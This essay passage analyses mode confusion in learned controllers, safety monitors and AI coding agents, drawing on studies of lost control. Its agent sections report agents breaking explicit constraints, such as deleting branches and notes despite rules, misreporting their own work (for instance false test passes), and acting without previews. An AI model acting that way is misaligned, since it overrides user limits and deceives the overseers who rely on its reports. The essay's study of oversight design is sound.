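In November 2026, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion reported in *Differentiable Exact Learning* extracted controllers that they could prove correct for inputs of any length. They trained small networks to do arithmetic and simulate simple computer programs. Each network reads one symbol at a time from a grid, writes a symbol and moves. They trained each network on what an expert program reads and does, but not on the expert's internal states.

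One method extracts a state machine from a neural network by recording the network's memory during many runs and grouping values that lie close together. If a group leads to inconsistent next states, the method halves the permitted distance and starts again. For another version of the network, whose weights represent probabilities, it takes the most likely transition in each case.

One network with 4,335 trainable parameters learned to simulate programs from 75 examples. The researchers proved that the controller extracted from it correctly simulates every program in a broad class, for inputs of any length. They obtained eight such proofs across their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, the researchers verified the arguments, and software checked the individual transitions.

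Testing could not have established this. The researchers built a 14-state controller that matches an 11-state addition program on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no general method can calculate how long the test inputs must be to rule out every such difference.

The proofs cover the extracted controllers. To extend a proof to the original network, Papazov and colleagues had to assume that the network's memory would keep following the extracted pattern in future runs, an assumption they supported with experiments. Their tasks have a known correct program to compare the extracted controller with. A controller trained to fly an aircraft may have no such reference, so an analyst could extract a state machine but would not know whether its unusual transitions were errors.

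Even a correct machine model may be too large to teach to an operator. Model reconciliation therefore explains only the differences between the machine model and the user model that make the operator's prediction wrong. If an operator's one mistake is not knowing about a timer, the explanation gives only the timer's rule. The method needs an accurate machine model and a good estimate of what the operator already believes.

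### A safety monitor adds a mode

When engineers can't fully verify a learned controller, they can add a safety monitor, a simple, verified component that overrides the controller when a safety limit is near. Each override is an indirect mode change.

Suppose an operator is inspecting a wall with a drone flown by a learned controller. Pressing a "closer" button makes the drone approach the wall. If the drone comes within 3 metres of the wall, a monitor gives control to a hand-written backup controller. The backup ignores the button, moves the drone back to 5 metres, and returns control to the learned controller. Nothing indicates either change of controller. The user model does not include the backup and has only one state, in which pressing "closer" always moves the drone towards the wall.

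| Event | Controller in charge | What the user model predicts for "closer" | What "closer" does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight begins at 6 metres | Learned | Drone approaches | Drone approaches |
| Drone comes within 3 metres | Backup | Drone approaches | Nothing, and the drone retreats |
| Drone reaches 5 metres | Learned | Drone approaches | Drone approaches |

The second row is an error state, and displaying the distance alone would not remove it. At 4 metres, the button works if the drone is approaching the wall but not if it is retreating after a takeover. As with the altitude capture, the operator would have to remember an earlier event to know what the button will do.

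A beep at each takeover does not prevent mode confusion, because the backup returns control silently. The new user model has two states, "button works" and "button ignored", and the beep moves it from the first to the second. When the backup returns control, the drone responds to the button again, but the user model is still in "button ignored". An operator who presses the button, expecting nothing to happen, will send the drone towards the wall.

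| Signal | Pairs that the search reaches | Error state |
|---|---|---|
| None | Learned and "works"; backup and "works" | Backup and "works" |
| Beep at takeover | Learned and "works"; backup and "ignored"; learned and "ignored" | Learned and "ignored" |
| Lamp on while the backup is in charge | Learned and "works"; backup and "ignored" | None |

The lamp removes the error state because it signals both changes. Like the light in Rushby's MD-88 model, it helps only if the operator looks at it before every press.

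A proof that the drone never comes within 2 metres of the wall would hold for all three designs, because the signal does not affect when the monitor intervenes.

Engineers wrote the monitor's switching rules, so nobody needed to look inside the learned controller to find these error states. Like the previous advisory in ACAS Xu, the monitor gives the analyst an explicit mode to work with. But the analyst can't tell from the monitor alone how often the mode will change. If retraining made the controller fly closer to the wall, takeovers could become routine without any change to the monitor.

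### An override the pilot need not notice

An override causes no surprise if it makes the machine do what the operator already expects. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to simplified versions of ACAS X in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They compare a set of networks with the original table at every point on a grid of encounters. Wherever a network gives the wrong advisory, they store the right one in a small lookup table. In use, the system checks this table first and runs the network only if there is no entry.

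The networks were right at an average of 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. The vertical system has about 36 million points, so its lookup table has to correct roughly 800,000 of them, and the table takes up 99.4% of the system's memory. The horizontal system needs about 5 megabytes and the vertical one about 223, so both would still fit on current avionics hardware. With a less accurate network, the system would need a larger table but would be just as correct on the grid.

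The pilot gets no signal when control passes between the network and the table, but doesn't need one, because the advisory is the same as the original table would have given. In Degani and Heymann's terms, the two sources can share one class. But the drone's backup and learned controller respond differently to the same button, so the operator has to be able to tell them apart.

The guarantee covers only the points on the grid. When an encounter falls between points, the system rounds it to the nearest one, whereas the original table-based systems blend the scores of neighbouring points, so the two could give different advisories near a boundary. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a guarantee for the continuous range to future work. The approach also requires a table with the right answer for every situation, which developers of most learned controllers do not have.

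### Waiting until the pilot has not responded

When the backup has to act differently from the operator, designers can reduce surprises by making takeovers rare. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to F-16 and F-35 fighter jets, takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. It predicts a collision from terrain maps and the aircraft's position, then warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, the system flies the aircraft away from the ground. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path and the pilot is aware of the situation.

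Its designers wanted to avoid unwanted takeovers. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened early would interrupt manoeuvres they had under control. By waiting, the system mostly leaves alert pilots alone and acts when the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, and an unconscious pilot can't be surprised by the takeover.

This design handles both mode changes better than the drone's monitor does. It warns the pilot before taking over, so a pilot who can respond can prevent the takeover, and it takes the pilot's awareness into account when returning control. Because it waits to intervene, a distracted pilot has little time to understand the warning. That is acceptable near the ground, where any delay in pulling up could be fatal, but it would be a poor reason to omit a display of who is in control afterwards.

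The same approach would suit the inspection drone less well, because its operator has a reason to stay close to the limit. Such operators may resist a takeover, as drivers of the Bremen wheelchair did when they pushed the joystick hard after the safety software intervened. That software was hand-written, so the drivers' reactions are evidence about overrides in general. Researchers could test whether learned controllers make the problem worse by putting the same monitor over a learned controller and a hand-written one, then comparing how often operators predict the takeovers.

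## AI coding agents: permissions that do not cover what the user thinks

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and publish code. A developer gives it a task in a code editor or a command-line window and supervises its work. As with the inspection drone, hand-written software surrounds the learned controller and can stop some of its actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

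Developers can limit an agent in several ways. A permission mode determines which actions need the developer's approval. A sandbox restricts the files and network connections that the agent's commands can reach. Developers can also give the model written instructions, in the chat or in a file, about what to do and what to avoid.

Ordinary software enforces permission rules and sandboxes whatever the model produces, while a written instruction works only if the model follows it. A developer can try to protect a folder either way, and may not know which kind of protection they have.

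### Thirty reports of lost control

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, studied public reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. A script ranked 1,161 reports by whether they seemed to describe a consequential action, an expectation about control and an attempt to intervene. Yan screened 106 of them and reconstructed 30 episodes.

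For each episode, Yan compared what the software enforced with the boundary the person had relied on when letting the agent continue without asking. This boundary is a small part of the person's mental model, and it often appears explicitly in the reports. Yan found four kinds of gap between this boundary and what the software enforced.

In 3 episodes, a hard control failed although the user had understood it correctly. In one, a Gemini CLI user wrote rules to stop the agent from ever deleting a branch (a separate line of work within a project) or running other dangerous commands. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent then deleted a branch twice. Another contributor reproduced the fault and found that the software loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer.

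In 17 episodes, the control existed, but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a subfolder and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there, but the software loaded them only when the agent opened a file with a dedicated reading tool. The agent used shell commands instead, and one of them wrote an invisible character into a document. The user found the corruption days later, after it had spread to the backups.

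In 5 episodes, the user treated a written instruction as if software enforced it. One Gemini CLI user asked the agent to leave recent notes alone and to show the old, unused ones before deleting them. The user expected to see a list, but the agent deleted thousands of current notes, which had no backup. The request had no punctuation, and a commenter pointed out that it could be misread.

In the other 5, the user did not know about something the agent or tool could do. One user had no reason to expect the email address they had signed in with to appear in their work. The software had included it in the text it gave the model, and the address ended up in the records of ten saved versions of the code.

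Yan describes the controls in the group of 17 as working as built. That fits the subfolder rules, but two of the 17 episodes came from a bug. Users who resumed a task in Codex's desktop app saw an outdated history because the app could not read a number stored as a decimal. The developers later merged a fix. Counting these two episodes as failed controls would change the split from 17 and 3 to 15 and 5, so invisible coverage would still be the most common problem in the sample.

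Some of the 17 involved hidden modes. A "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off one user's project permissions for three days, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem. In Codex's desktop app, users who had selected full access told the agent to delete files, but it could not, because a hidden policy for each task overrode the setting on the screen.

### Noticing and stopping

No report described noticing a problem before the action began. The person noticed during the action in 9 episodes, after it but before further effects in 5, and only after damage in 16.

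The zero results partly from how Yan chose the reports. Each had to describe an agent's action, or a change in its controls, that had real consequences. A report of a missing rule that someone noticed and fixed in time would seldom have qualified. People are also more likely to report a fault after losing work, which could have raised the figure of 16.

The interventions fully contained the problem in 6 episodes, partly contained it in 8 and failed in 8. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking for unsaved work. The user probably meant that nothing more should happen, but a word typed into the chat is a written instruction that the model has to interpret.

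Yan's counts can't show how often such failures happen or which product is safer. Yan deliberately chose well-documented incidents, coded them alone and did not carry out a planned check of the coding's consistency. An AI assistant proposed some of the codes. In 12 of the 30 episodes, the explanation of what went wrong rests only on the reporter's account. Yan stopped with 510 promising reports unread, although Yan was still finding new kinds of technical fault in each batch.

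### The subfolder rules as two state machines

Two small state machines can illustrate the subfolder episode. In the machine model, the rules are either loaded or not, and once loaded they stay loaded for the session. In the user model, the agent either has not yet worked in the subfolder or is working there under the rules. Anthropic's user guide *Steering Claude Code* supports this user model by describing rules for part of a project as loading "only when they are relevant".

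| Event | Machine model | User model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Rules not loaded | Not yet in subfolder | Models agree |
| Agent's first action there uses the reading tool | Rules loaded | Working under the rules | Models agree |
| Agent's first action there is a shell edit | Rules not loaded | Working under the rules | Error state |

The search reaches three of the four pairs, one of which is an error state. The agent leaves the error state as soon as it uses the reading tool to open any file in the subfolder. A user who tested the rules by asking the agent to read a file would therefore see them work, and could reasonably conclude that they always do.

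The agent may have changed since. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such rules load when the agent uses its reading, writing or editing tools in the subfolder, or views a single file there with a shell command. The documentation does not mention shell commands that change a file without displaying it, so the agent may still be able to reach this error state. Users can enter a command to see which instruction files have loaded, but they are unlikely to do so unless they already suspect a problem.

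### Where the translation stops

The two state machines show whether the rules reached the model, but not whether the model followed them. Anthropic tells users that instruction files are "context, not enforced configuration", that the model follows long files less reliably, and that it may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

Even when the loaded rules include "ask before deleting anything", the agent may either ask or delete the file without asking. No single transition therefore represents the instruction, as with other controllers that can respond differently to the same event.

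If the machine model included both outcomes, the search would find a violation of every written instruction, even one that the agent breaks once in a million runs. A developer could use the results to list the boundaries that depend on instructions alone, but not to tell which of them are reliable enough.

Attaching probabilities would be more useful if anyone knew them. If an agent had a 1% chance of breaking an instruction at each action, and each action were independent of the others, the chance of at least one violation in 100 actions would be:

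1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The failed deny rules are easier to model because they have a fixed transition. If the agent issues a forbidden shell command, the command runs. An engineer could find and correct this in the program's code, but no line of code determines whether the model will follow an instruction written in natural language.

### What developers object to

A larger study gives some idea of how instructions fail in ordinary work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine. An episode could have more than one label:

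| What the agent did | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |

These are shares of the failures, so they do not give the missing probability. Estimating it would also require counting the instructions that agents followed. Developers may fix small coding errors without mentioning them, which would make broken constraints look relatively more common.

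The study shows that independence between these failures is a poor assumption. When a session had at least one, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the first had none. A difficult project or a badly written instruction file could cause this pattern, which a calculation that treated every action alike would miss.

Broken constraints are much more prominent here than in Yan's sample, where only 5 of 30 episodes involved a written instruction treated as enforced. This is probably because most violations are easy to correct. Tang and colleagues found that about 90% of episodes resulted only in lost effort or trust, so few would lead to a detailed public report. Somebody still had to notice the violations, however. Only 9% of episodes had a resolution visible in the session, and in 91% of those the agent corrected the problem after the developer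 objected.

Misreporting is a problem mostly absent from the earlier analyses. On flight 214, the display correctly showed HOLD, and the pilots overlooked it. A coding agent's statement that a test has passed also works as an annunciation, but the model generates it about its own work, and it can be false. A developer who reads every message carefully can therefore still be misled. Checking the test program's own output would avoid this, since that output does not depend on the model.

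Misalignment per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of the remaining cases. This may be only because coding errors fell faster.

### An email nobody previewed

An agent can also surprise someone by doing what they asked. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without first showing it to the student, and all 20 students raised this as a concern.

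The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused for a review.

Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. They distinguish it from automation surprise because the students understood what the agent had done and mostly thought the agent had done it well. Under the broader definition of an automation surprise, a student who expected a preview was also surprised. That student's user model has a step for approving the draft, and the machine can send the email while the user model is still at that step, which is a blocking state. The researchers did not record what each student expected beforehand, so they can't separate surprise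 from regret.

Quality may also have mattered more than the researchers suggest. Students rated the email task the least successful of the five, at 3.70, while the others scored at least 4.30. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and another agent might have shown a preview. The clearest surprise was in a different task, where 8 of the 20 students had not expected the agent to save their schedule as a file.

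### Approving and interrupting

The students most often asked for better previews and stronger confirmation prompts. Developers already see many such prompts, and the evidence suggests they stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove inattention.

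An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

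A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About half of command-line users have written rules that allow certain shell commands without asking, and many of these rules allow any command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python. Anthropic regards such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing everything, because the agent can use Python to do almost anything. A developer who thinks of the rule as permission to run Python scripts may not realise how much it allows.

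Experienced users seem to replace approval with monitoring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Monitoring works only if the developer can see the problem in time to act, and most of the people in Yan's sample noticed too late.

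Developers also cannot count on the agent to ask when it is unsure. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *SWE-chat*, a collection of sessions that open-source developers chose to share. Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5% and objected to the result in 45.7%. The two samples contain different users and tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Tang and colleagues also used 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so their findings are not fully independent of it.

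In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several of its plans to auto mode, in which a trained classifier reviews each action and the developer sees far fewer prompts. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the developer, which is an indirect mode change. The mode can also affect other controls. In the subfolder episode, auto mode included an instruction to prefer shell commands, which did not load the user's rules.

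### Older display rules and newer remedies

Aviation regulators addressed part of this problem in 1978, when the FAA amended its rule on flight guidance systems. Rosenkrans's account of the rule omits this amendment. The 1978 version, reproduced in the FAA's *14CFR 25.1329* (2022), required a display of the current mode for autopilots that could connect to navigation equipment, and the position of a selector switch did not count as a display. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still does not accept switch position and also requires the display to show armed modes, transitions and reversions.

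Like a selector switch, a settings page shows what the user chose, not what the software is doing. The Gemini CLI user checked the list of deny rules, and the Codex users could see that they had selected full access, but in both cases something else determined what happened.

| What the user needs to see | Does the aviation rule require it? | Coding-agent episode |
|---|---|---|
| The mode in force, not just the setting | Yes | Full access that did not allow deletions |
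| Changes of mode | Yes | Demo mode that switched off permissions |
| Which actions a control covers | Not explicitly | Subfolder rules that shell edits bypassed |
| Which saved state a recovery restores | No | Resumed task that showed an old history |

Yan proposes that interfaces show where each permission applies, what state the agent is in after a stop, and what a recovery will restore. These proposals reasonably extend the aviation rule, but nobody has tested them on users, and they could crowd the screen. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) draws on 120 articles to recommend signals that people can tell apart even in a crowded display. For a coding agent, the most useful distinction would be between rules that software enforces and instructions that the model may not follow.

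Confirmation prompts would probably work better if they were rare. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, a developer who had to confirm only those actions would see about one prompt per 125 actions. However, the software would have to identify irreversible actions, and it may lack information about the backups that determine whether a deletion can be undone.

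Teaching people how the system works may not be enough. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had also learned how the assistant worked understood it better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Supervising a coding agent is a different task, but the result is a reason to test whether an explanation makes developers check more or only feel more confident.

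The most dependable fix is to turn written instructions into hard controls wherever possible. Some people in Yan's sample did this after their incidents. One added a hook, a small program that checks each action before it runs and can block it. But a hook can enforce only conditions that software can test. A hook that required approval before any deletion would have given the Gemini CLI user a chance to save the notes, but it could not have identified which notes were "unused" because the user had never written down a definition.
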